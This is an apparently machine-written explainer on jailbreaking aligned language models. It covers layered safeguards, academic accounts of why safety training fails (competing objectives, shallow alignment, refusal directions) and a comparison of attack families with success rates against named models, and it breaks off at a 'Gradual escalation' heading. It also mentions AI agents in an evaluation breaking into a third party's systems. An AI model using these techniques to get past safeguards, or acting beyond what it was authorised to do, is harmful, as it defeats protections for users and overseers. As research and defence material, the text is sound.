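# Jailbreak attacks on aligned language models and how developers and regulators respond

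## What a jailbreak is and which protections it has to defeat

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI language model to produce something its safeguards are meant to prevent. The input is usually ordinary text, such as a made-up story or a long conversation that gradually moves toward a forbidden subject, and it doesn't change the model. Developers treat jailbreaks as a security problem because the strongest models can now give real help with serious harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, rates Astra as able to find unknown security flaws and turn them into attacks on well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

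The term "jailbreaking" was used for mobile phones before it was used for chatbots. After Apple released the iPhone in 2007, hobbyists used it to describe removing the phone's limits on what software it would run, which US copyright rules have permitted since 2010. Chatbot users borrowed the word soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within weeks, people on Reddit were sharing "Do Anything Now" prompts, which told ChatGPT to play a character that had no rules. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites researchers who later identified 131 communities of jailbreak prompts on Reddit, Discord and similar platforms. Unlike jailbreaking a phone, which makes a lasting change to the owner's device, jailbreaking ChatGPT does not alter the system, which OpenAI runs and monitors.

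### How a model learns to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks in numerical form. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, building even a whole essay one token at a time. The company's instructions, the user's question and any web page the model has opened all sit in the same sequence, with no separate input for rules. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the context window, the most text a model can take into account at once, to working memory.

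The model learns these probabilities in pretraining. Developers run it over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. At this stage the model continues text, but Anthropic notes in its developer documentation that it is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. It has also learned a good deal of chemistry, microbiology and computer security, and will continue a dangerous passage as readily as a harmless one.

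Safety training comes afterward. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the main model further, using the second model's scores as the reward. In the variant that uses AI feedback, another model makes the comparisons, following principles written by people. When the raters or the principles favour declining a harmful request, the main model learns to decline.

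A model produces a refusal token by token, like any other answer. Training has made "I can't help with that" very probable after certain requests, but the dangerous knowledge is still in the parameters, which is one reason a different wording can bring it out. Refusals can also be partial. OpenAI trains its models to give "safe completions", which answer the harmless part of a request and leave out the rest.

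Developers want models to refuse some requests mainly to prevent what they call uplift. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes uplift as help toward serious harm that a malicious person could not have got elsewhere, such as from a search engine. But much advanced knowledge is dual use, meaning the same answer can help both a security engineer and a criminal hacker. A developer that refuses more requests will therefore turn away more honest users.

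### The path of one request

Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a failing experiment on a respiratory virus might be a vaccine researcher or might be trying to make a weapon. OpenAI lists this among the kinds of help that its monitoring systems restrict, on top of the refusals it has trained into the model.

Before the request reaches the model, the company's software puts a system prompt in front of it. This is a set of standing instructions about the assistant's role and limits, which the user normally does not see. It adds tokens to the sequence, which shifts the probabilities of what follows, but it does not inspect anything. Anthropic found that its mid-2026 models had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely fixed the problem by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. Such a fix applies only to the product whose prompt the company has changed.

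The request also goes to an input classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that blocks requests it judges harmful, based on the user's words and perhaps the earlier conversation. Developers handle flagged requests in different ways. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user it had done so. According to Anthropic's early figures, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company sold the same underlying model, with some of the safeguards lifted, to a few trusted partners as Claude Mythos 5.

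If the request gets through, the main model processes everything in its context window and either answers or refuses. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs activation classifiers at this point, which monitor the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce each token. When the pattern in these numbers suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text going to the user while a second check examines the content, and then either blocks the answer or lets it continue.

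An output classifier examines the model's answer. It has an advantage over the input classifier because a heavily disguised request may still lead to a plainly dangerous reply. At OpenAI, a fast classifier first picks out messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower model, trained to reason about safety rules, then sorts the response into a threat category and blocks it if the risk is high.

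Account monitoring can detect misuse that a single exchange does not reveal, such as a harmful project split into steps that each look acceptable and spread over several sessions. OpenAI reviews accounts that cross certain risk thresholds and may tighten their limits, ask the user to apply for vetted access, or ban them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model also refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that span many requests.

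The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes this layering, which security engineers call defence in depth, as the strategy developers are now adopting. Its value depends on whether the layers fail on different inputs. If three layers each miss one attack in ten and their failures are independent, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If every layer misses the same attacks, one in ten gets through. For this reason, OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

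Jailbreaking a model is different from jailbreaking a product, and published figures often cover only the model. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran that test on the main model alone, without classifiers, and used prompts that attacker models had written to break earlier models. The score is therefore weak evidence of how often an attack on the complete system would succeed.

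### Where the definition draws its line

Researchers often write the definition in symbols. In the version that *SoK* (2026), a review of robustness against jailbreaks, sets out, an attacker starts from a harmful request H that the model M would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation T, which may be a disguise, a story or a translation, and sends T(H). The jailbreak succeeds if

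Judge(M(T(H)), H) = true,

where Judge is a test of whether the response fulfils the intent of the original request. The judge gets H and not T(H), since the disguise may have changed the wording beyond recognition. A rambling reply that never declines but gives the attacker nothing useful is a failure under this rule.

The definition excludes ordinary mistakes by requiring that the model would normally refuse H. A model has not been jailbroken if it invents a court case, or if it answers a plainly worded harmful request because its training never covered the subject. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) similarly separates cases in which a classifier fails to notice dangerous content from those in which a user tricks it. Harm can also occur without a malicious user. In 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity evaluation broke into a third party's systems, in what OpenAI calls the Hugging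 Face incident. OpenAI treats unauthorised action by the model as a separate danger from misuse and monitors for it separately.

People most often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, in which hostile instructions arrive inside material that the model reads for someone else. For example, a stranger might send an email containing a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, and the assistant that handles the recipient's email might obey. The user is the victim, and no safety rule forbids forwarding mail. Willison (2024), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. The web page *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions, under which prompt injection requires a program that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking attacks the safety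 filters in the model.

Pillar Security's *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks* points out that two widely used catalogues of threats, from OWASP and MITRE, list jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The two categories overlap. If the stranger's email had caused the assistant to write malicious software, the attack would have used injection to break a safety rule. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a workable test, under which an injection counts as a jailbreak only when it bypasses an explicit safety policy, so redirecting the assistant to some other permitted task does not count.

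Someone who has a copy of a model's parameters can remove its refusals altogether by fine-tuning it, or training it further. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 272 studies, classifies this as a jailbreak attack. It is better to keep it separate, because the attacker has changed the model and no longer needs a clever input. The remedies also differ, because a developer can retrain a classifier to catch a new kind of prompt but cannot reach a modified copy on somebody else's computer.

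The definition is harder to apply to software repair. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Fable 5 after learning of a reported bypass. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Programmers make that request every day. The company's fuller account at the end of the month added that Amazon researchers had found the technique, and that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

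Whether this was a jailbreak depends on which part of the output one considers. Under Anthropic's published list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, fixing simple or already identified flaws is allowed, while developing exploits should be blocked. Finding flaws that other models can also find is low-risk, but the classifiers block a large share of it as a "safety margin", so that fewer dangerous requests get through. A user who gets a low-risk request of this kind past the classifiers has beaten the safeguard without obtaining anything it is ultimately meant to prevent. Anthropic called the episode routine defensive work, which describes the flaw-finding better than the exploit code.

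Anthropic's stronger argument was that the bypass had little consequence. Every model it tested, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. The bypass was therefore real, but its capability gain (what it gave an attacker beyond the tools already available) was close to zero. The definition covers only whether someone got past a safeguard, so how much a bypass matters has to be judged separately. Some successful bypasses don't matter at all. For example, Anthropic doesn't try to stop people from extracting Claude's system prompt, which it publishes anyway.

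### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour or a few. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of prohibited requests, and OpenAI's definition adds that the attacker should not have to redesign it for each one. Anthropic described universal jailbreaks more strictly in its launch announcement for Fable 5, as letting the user interact with the model "as if its safeguards were not present". Three weeks later it used a looser description, a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. A method that unblocked all prohibited cybersecurity requests but no biology requests would be universal under the later description but arguably not under the earlier one.

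Because of these differences, two public claims about Fable 5 can both be true. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker who specialises in jailbreaks, claimed to have "liberated" the model shortly after its release, using several AI agents to do the prompting and obtaining useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and other sensitive topics. At the end of June, Anthropic still held that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model. Getting answers on several topics does not show that one technique works throughout each topic, or that it works without new effort each time.

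Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because serious harm usually takes many steps. OpenAI assumes that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help, so a single leaked answer would not take them far. A universal jailbreak would let them keep getting that help. Before Fable 5's release, outside testers in a paid bug-hunting programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding one, although the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress toward one in a short trial. Neither OpenAI nor Fable 5's developer expects to rule out universal jailbreaks, but both aim to make them slow and expensive to find.

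### What an attacker can see and change

How hard it is to find a jailbreak depends on the attacker's access to the model. Hong and colleagues use the standard terms, in which black-box access means only sending inputs and reading outputs, gray-box access adds limited signals such as token probabilities, and white-box access includes the parameters. In practice, people use a model in one of three settings.

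| Setting | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can change | Safeguards still in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Answers, refusals, some notices of a block | Messages and uploaded files | All of them |
| Programming interface | The same, sometimes with token probabilities | Also the developer's instructions, some generation settings and the number of automated attempts | Safety training, classifiers and account monitoring |
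| Full weights | Parameters and every internal computation | Anything, including the parameters | Safety training, until someone removes it |

The programming interface lets a customer's software send requests directly, which makes it easy to try thousands of variations of a prompt. It also complicates monitoring, since one customer may serve many people through a single account. OpenAI lets these customers attach an identifier for each end user, so it can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

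Even small amounts of feedback help an attacker. A notice that a weaker model has taken over is a courtesy to honest users, but an attacker can also use it to learn which attempts the classifier caught. Because such information helps in finding jailbreaks, companies give their authorised testers more of it than the public gets. The outside firms that tested Astra could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, and OpenAI's testers could read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies.

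Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it themselves, so the developer has no account to ban. Any classifier is a separate program that the attacker can leave switched off. The attacker can also compute exactly how each change to a prompt alters the probability of a refusal. Hong and colleagues note that text strings found this way can also work on other models, so access to one model's weights can help an attacker jailbreak another that they can reach only through a chat window.

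## Why safety training can be bypassed

Researchers have several overlapping explanations for why some inputs get a model to give answers that safety training taught it to withhold. Most of the detailed evidence comes from small open-weight models, because outsiders can't examine the internals of the strongest ones.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known account, which proposes two ways that safety training fails. The first is "competing objectives". A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals usually agree, but an attacker can make them conflict by adding an instruction that is harmless in itself but hard to follow while refusing, such as a rule about the wording of the reply. Training penalises a model for ignoring harmless instructions,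 so it tends to follow the rule. Once the reply has begun cooperatively, a refusal would be an unlikely continuation.

To test this, Wei and colleagues used 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses). When they added instructions that ruled out the usual language of refusal, GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 25% of the requests. When they reversed those instructions, it answered none. The content of the instructions therefore mattered, not just the presence of extra text. *SoK*, the 2026 review of jailbreak robustness, similarly attributes the success of persuasion and role-play to models' general tendency to be helpful and follow instructions.

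The second failure, "mismatched generalisation", arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may learn to read an obscure format from the web without seeing an example of a refusal in it. GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful requests when both the request and the reply were in a standard computer encoding. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand the encoded text.

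Combining several simple techniques worked much better than using one. The strongest combination succeeded on 94% of the requests to GPT-4 and 81% of those to Anthropic's Claude v1.3. An attacker who could choose the best of 28 methods for each request succeeded every time on both models. Anthropic seemed to have trained Claude against harmful role-play, and all the role-play attacks on it failed, but other kinds of attack still worked.

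Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve either problem, because competing objectives come from what training rewards, and a larger model has more abilities for safety training to cover. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that can't decode a message can't flag a dangerous request in it.

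Both categories are useful for devising new attacks, which is some evidence for them, but the researchers could see only the outputs of GPT-4 and Claude and called their confirmation indirect. A successful jailbreak is also easy to assign to one category or the other after the fact. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair a "prominent hypothesis" and the causes insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new support for mismatched generalisation, from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist one at a time. That result is somewhat ambiguous, since a combined attack may also put more pressure on the model to be helpful.

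### Shallow alignment

A more precise explanation concerns where in an answer safety training has its effect. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the safety-trained versions of two open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with the versions that had only been through pretraining. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer written in advance, and measured how much the two versions disagreed about the next token at each position k in the answer:

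Dₖ = D_KL( π_aligned(· | x, y₍<k₎) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₍<k₎) )

Here x is the request and y₍<k₎ is the part of the harmful answer before position k. Each π term gives one model's probabilities for every possible next token, and π_aligned is the safety-trained model's. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For each possible token, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the aligned model's probability to the base model's, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the aligned model's probabilities. A value of zero means the two models make identical predictions.

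The divergence between the models with and without safety training was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer had started, the safety-trained model continued it much as the other model would have. Qi and colleagues called this shallow alignment.

It can look like thorough safety because the probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂ | x, h₁) × P(h₃ | x, h₁, h₂) × …

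Training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor, the probability of the opening token h₁. If something else supplies the opening, the rest of the harmful answer is as likely as before. An opening can also make harmful answers less likely. Starting the base models' replies with a stock refusal phrase cut the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma, using the most effective phrase for each. These models had received no safety training, but they had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining usually go on declining.

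Safety training does little to change what a model writes after the first few words of an answer. People who write example answers don't normally start explaining a crime and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once those reliably open with a refusal, there are few harmful openings to correct. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. Training changes parameters in proportion to a gradient, which measures how much a small change in each parameter would alter the model's predictions. If the base model already gives the next token of a refusal a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at that position is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. With ε at 0.01, the limit is about 0.14C. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict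 most of the rest, so training on those later words changes the parameters little.

The proof assumes that later tokens have probabilities close to 1, which is unusual in ordinary prose. Lyu and colleagues found that probabilities rose sharply after the opening in two Llama models, but they count a probability of about 0.5 as high for open-ended text, so their measurements support only a weaker version of the assumption. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes the same pattern to early tokens receiving a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction.

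Qi and colleagues also tested whether deeper training would help. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal, along with harmless examples to preserve its usefulness. The divergence at later positions increased, and the model became more resistant to several attacks.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
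| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with altered generation settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. But the optimised text still worked about half as often as before, so shallowness can't be the whole explanation. The deeper model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples. Six small updates of this kind had raised the original model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, with the largest changes in the first few tokens.

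Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage placed partway through even a long refusal could turn the rest of the answer harmful. They concluded that a model has to learn to recover at any point in its answer, which takes more than extending refusals by a few dozen tokens. A user can easily supply part of the reply with an open-weight model, but usually can't in a chat window. A chat user can still get a similar effect by making a cooperative opening more likely, which is how the instructions in Wei and colleagues' experiments seem to have worked.

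Newer training methods can spread the effect further into the reply. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), the average suppression of harmful tokens at positions 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) moves most of the change into an assessment the model writes before its reply. It still describes current models in general as shallowly aligned, but it cites Qi and colleagues' 2024 paper, which is weak evidence about the closed models of late 2026.

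### The refusal direction

Other researchers have looked for refusal in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that OpenAI's activation classifiers monitor. A model has a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of these numbers for each token. This list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the difference between two points gives a direction.

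Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran models on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

The researchers calculated r at every layer and at several token positions just after the instruction, and kept the version that most strongly affected refusals in a separate set of examples. This shows only a correlation, because harmful and harmless instructions differ in many ways. They then removed the component along r from the activations, and the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. Adding r made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying it could be dangerous.

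"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (2024) found that chat models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when a single direction was removed from their internal activations. The finding held in 13 open-weight models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction barely affected most tests of knowledge and reasoning, although scores on a test of truthfulness fell. The harmful knowledge had evidently survived safety training, and much of what that training had added could be disabled with little effect on the models' other abilities.

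The experiment altered the models' internal computation, which a chatbot user can't do. To connect it with ordinary jailbreaks, Arditi and colleagues studied a string of computer-optimised text that jailbroke a small model with 1.8 billion parameters. Adding the string to harmful requests reduced the refusal signal to about the level seen for harmless requests, while random text of the same length had little effect. The components that contributed most to refusal shifted their attention from the harmful request to the added string. This is a plausible mechanism, but the evidence covers only one string and one model. The researchers also warned that r might represent something like "danger" rather than refusal.

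The basic method still works on newer small models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts a refusal direction from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and checks it with the same two interventions. Later work has corrected the idea that there is only one such direction.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimising their effect on refusals instead of averaging activations. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which any direction could control refusal. They also found separate directions that barely influenced each other. In one small Gemma model, removing four or more of these together produced more jailbreaks than removing Arditi and colleagues' direction. Blocking one direction may therefore leave others that still produce refusals, and monitoring only one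 may miss an attack that works through another.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, incomplete questions and tasks the model can't do. Each category had its own direction, but adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. This helps to explain why a single direction had seemed enough to account for refusal. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests.

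Jailbreak methods also differ in how they affect a model's internal activations. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and trained small classifiers to predict from five models' activations which attempts would succeed. The classifiers were at least 70% accurate on methods they had seen in training. On a method left out of training, average accuracy was usually below 70%, and some classifiers did worse than guessing. Non-linear classifiers, which can detect patterns that don't lie along a single direction, gave the researchers more reliable control over whether a model complied than linear ones did. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, also found that jailbreak prompts leave recognisable patterns across a model's layers, but they caution that a layer where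 the pattern is clear may not cause the jailbreak.

Recognising harm is also distinct from refusing. *Minionese* (2026) describes 2025 experiments by Zhao and colleagues that found separate internal directions for the two, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this internal signal of harm becomes clearer as a harmful answer continues, if it is read at an inserted marker like the one that opens the assistant's turn. Mismatched generalisation can't fully explain such cases, because the model has recognised the harm but still doesn't refuse.

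### Whether some prompt must always work

No amount of this kind of training can be enough, according to one theoretical argument. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, any undesired behaviour that training makes rare but does not eliminate can be brought out by some prompt.

1. Every sentence has a score for the behaviour in question, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. A model's behaviour is the average score of the sentences it produces.
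2. The model's probabilities are a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one, P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊. The share α of the bad component may be tiny, but is above zero.
3. The bad component stays bad after any prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ.
4. The two components write distinguishably. On text typical of the bad component, their predictions for the next sentence differ by more than β on average, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

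The conclusion follows from the way probabilities change with new evidence. Before any prompt, the bad component has almost no influence. Each sentence in its style is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, so it increases the weight of P₋ in what comes next, by a factor of at least about e^β on average. After enough such sentences, the bad component dominates. Wolf and colleagues showed that some prompt brings the average score below γ + ε, for any positive ε, with a length in sentences of

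(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

Because the formula depends on the logarithm of 1/α, reducing α a millionfold adds only about 14/β sentences to the prompt. For Llama models, the researchers estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20, so with ε at 0.1 the formula gives roughly one to seven sentences. They also suspected that safety training raises β while lowering α, which would make the bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger deliberately.

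Premise 3 is the most demanding. A language model gives almost any text some probability, but that doesn't mean it contains a component that would behave badly after every prompt. The researchers could not extract such a component from a real model, so they used a copy of Llama 2 that they had fine-tuned to behave badly. About three sentences of text from this copy did make the original model behave badly. But the behaviours they tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which don't require expertise, whereas helping to build a weapon requires knowledge that a model does not gain by becoming willing to help.

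The theorem also doesn't establish how hard the prompt would be to find. Even a short prompt can take a very long search, just as a short password can be hard to guess. The proof gives a method, sampling text from the bad component, but someone attacking a closed model has no copy of that component to sample from. An attacker who can download and fine-tune a similar model is in a better position.

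The result also concerns a model with fixed parameters, not the complete product. Wolf and colleagues considered one addition, where the system generates n answers and returns the best. This lengthens the required prompt by only (log n)/β sentences. However, such a system returns an answer even if all n are bad, while a system with an output classifier can return nothing. The theorem does not establish whether a prompt that changes the model's behaviour would also pass an input classifier and produce an answer that passes an output classifier before the developer bans the account.

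### Reasoning models and more capable models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This might help with shallow alignment in particular, since the model can examine a request before it begins its answer. Some earlier studies found that longer reasoning made refusals more consistent.

Results from 2025 and 2026 are less encouraging. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes "self-jailbreak", in which a model's reasoning first identifies a request as harmful and later overrides that judgement. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that in many poorly aligned reasoning models, the refusal signal stays strong for most of the reasoning and then drops sharply just before the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that, under its attack, the signal weakened as the reasoning grew longer. These failures resemble those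 of ordinary chat models that recognise harm but don't refuse, except that in reasoning models the recognition sometimes appears in plain text. Developers can train good behaviour into the additional reasoning steps, but those steps also create more opportunities for failure.

Greater capability also has mixed effects. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) tested models by inserting a harmful question and a short jailbreak into their reasoning, and found that the smallest model in each family was the most resistant. A chatbot user normally can't write into the reasoning, so this is mainly a concern for open-weight models. By contrast, in Wei and colleagues' tests, the most effective role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 75% of those to the stronger GPT-4. The encoded requests worked better on GPT-4, because GPT-3.5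 Turbo couldn't understand them.

GPT-6 Astra's higher score on older jailbreak prompts suggests that the newest models refuse more of the attacks developers already know about. However, these prompts would not reveal a weakness introduced by a model's new abilities.

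## Techniques that people write by hand

A handwritten jailbreak uses an idea that a person came up with, such as hiding a request inside a story. Researchers who test such an idea on hundreds of requests often have a language model word the prompts. This blurs the distinction from automated attacks, in which software also searches for what works.

Handwritten jailbreaks fall into seven families according to what they exploit: role-play and fiction, claims of authority or purpose, disguise, splitting a goal into parts, gradual escalation, many-shot prompting, and inputs in images or audio. Most depend on competing objectives or mismatched generalisation, and several depend on both.

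In their review of jailbreak robustness, Xu, Hu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models, using harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The table gives success rates on four of the models for seven attacks built on ideas like these.

| Idea (name of the attack) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | o1-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing as a harmless task (ReNeLLM) | 83.0% | 68.5% | 79.5% | 81.0% |
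| Persuasion (PAP) | 62.5% | 10.0% | 15.0% | 66.0% |
| Translation (MultiJail) | 68.5% | 2.0% | 17.0% | 28.0% |
| Cipher (CipherChat) | 9.5% | 0.5% | 42.5% | 50.0% |
| Computer code (CodeAttacker) | 49.5% | 33.0% | 40.0% | 80.0% |
| Splitting (DrAttack) | 26.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 46.0% |
| Multi-turn conversation (ActorBreaker) | 70.0% | 53.0% | 35.5% | 64.5% |

Newer models aren't necessarily safer. OpenAI's o1-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted most of these attacks much better than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from 2025, did not.

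### Role-play, fiction and claimed authority

In a role-play jailbreak, the user asks the model to answer as a character who has no rules, or to write a story that contains the forbidden material. This exploits competing objectives, because refusing would mean breaking character and ignoring an instruction.

The best-known handwritten jailbreak prompts work poorly on some newer models. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu et al., 2025) tested three of the most popular prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website on nine models, using 160 questions that large AI providers' policies forbid. One prompt, AIM, which casts the model as an amoral adviser, worked on 99% of the questions with GPT-3.5 and 62% with GPT-4, but on none with Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 answered 39% of the same questions when asked plainly, since many concerned milder matters such as political activities, so adding the jailbreak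 made it refuse more often. Chu and colleagues suspect that such models have learned to recognise the prompts themselves.

Less familiar fictional framings still have some effect. Hong and colleagues ran 16 attacks on six hosted models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Nesting one story inside another succeeded on 19.5% of requests, and rephrasing the request as a question about the past succeeded on 19.0%. The models answered 10.3% of the same requests when asked directly.

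ReNeLLM uses a more ordinary fictional setting, presenting the request as part of a routine task such as writing code. It had the highest average success rate in Xu and colleagues' tests, about 67%, although it failed every time on Qwen2.5-Max. Its results also varied more between repeated attempts than those of any other attack. It succeeded 32.2% of the time on Hong and colleagues' newer set of models.

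Other prompts also set helpfulness against refusal by giving the model a reason to help, such as a profession, a research purpose or an expert's endorsement. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) describes PAP, which has a language model use a catalogue of persuasion techniques to make the request more convincing. PAP worked on most requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on only 6.2% of those to Hong and colleagues' six hosted models. Plain requests succeeded more often, so the justification seems to have made these models slightly more likely to refuse. Clumsy rewriting may also have lowered the rate, since the much weaker GPT-4o-mini rewrote the requests.

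Developers can't solve this problem by training models to treat every stated purpose as suspect, because honest professionals also state their purposes. A model can't check who is typing in a chat window, so vetted access programs check users' identities outside the conversation.

### Disguise and splitting

Disguised requests rely on mismatched generalisation. The disguise might be a cipher, a rare language, ASCII art or a programming exercise. It can also get past filters that look for particular words.

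Capable models are often more vulnerable to disguised requests, as Wei and colleagues' tests with encoded text suggested. Chu and colleagues found that translating questions into Zulu produced success rates of 79% on GPT-3.5 and 76% on GPT-4, but only 18% on Vicuna, a small open-weight model that answered 52% of the questions when they were asked in plain English. Hong and colleagues saw the same effect in Ministral-8B, which complied with 55.2% of plain harmful requests but only 24.8% on average after the 16 attacks had rewritten them. In some cases the model failed to interpret the rewritten request. A low attack success rate on disguised requests is therefore weak evidence that a small model is safe.

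Translation has since become less effective against the better-defended closed models, as the results for MultiJail show. Hong and colleagues' translation attack had a success rate of only 9.0%, but it used Spanish and French, which safety training probably covers well. Disguising requests as code has stayed effective for longer. CodeChameleon, which scrambles a request and presents it as a programming problem, was the most successful of the 16 attacks on the hosted models, with an average success rate of 56.3%. It succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4.1 and 68% to Claude Sonnet 4. On GPT-5.2, most fixed disguises had success rates close to zero.

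Splitting attacks divide a harmful request into parts that each look harmless. DrAttack breaks the request into phrases, replaces some with innocent-looking substitutes and has the model reconstruct the meaning. It also relies on mismatched generalisation, because a model that has learned to refuse recognisably harmful wording may not refuse when it has to assemble the harmful meaning itself.

DrAttack averaged 63% across Chu and colleagues' nine models and 17.2% across Hong and colleagues' six. Better safety training may account for some of that difference, but the tests also differ. Even on the same model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Chu and colleagues measured 80% and Xu and colleagues 26.5%, using different questions and judges. A related attack called DRA, which combines splitting with disguise, reached 43.8% on the hosted models and 91% on one of them, DeepSeek-V3. All these tests put the parts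 in a single prompt, so they don't measure what happens when someone spreads a project over several conversations, which account monitoring is meant to catch.

### Gradual escalation

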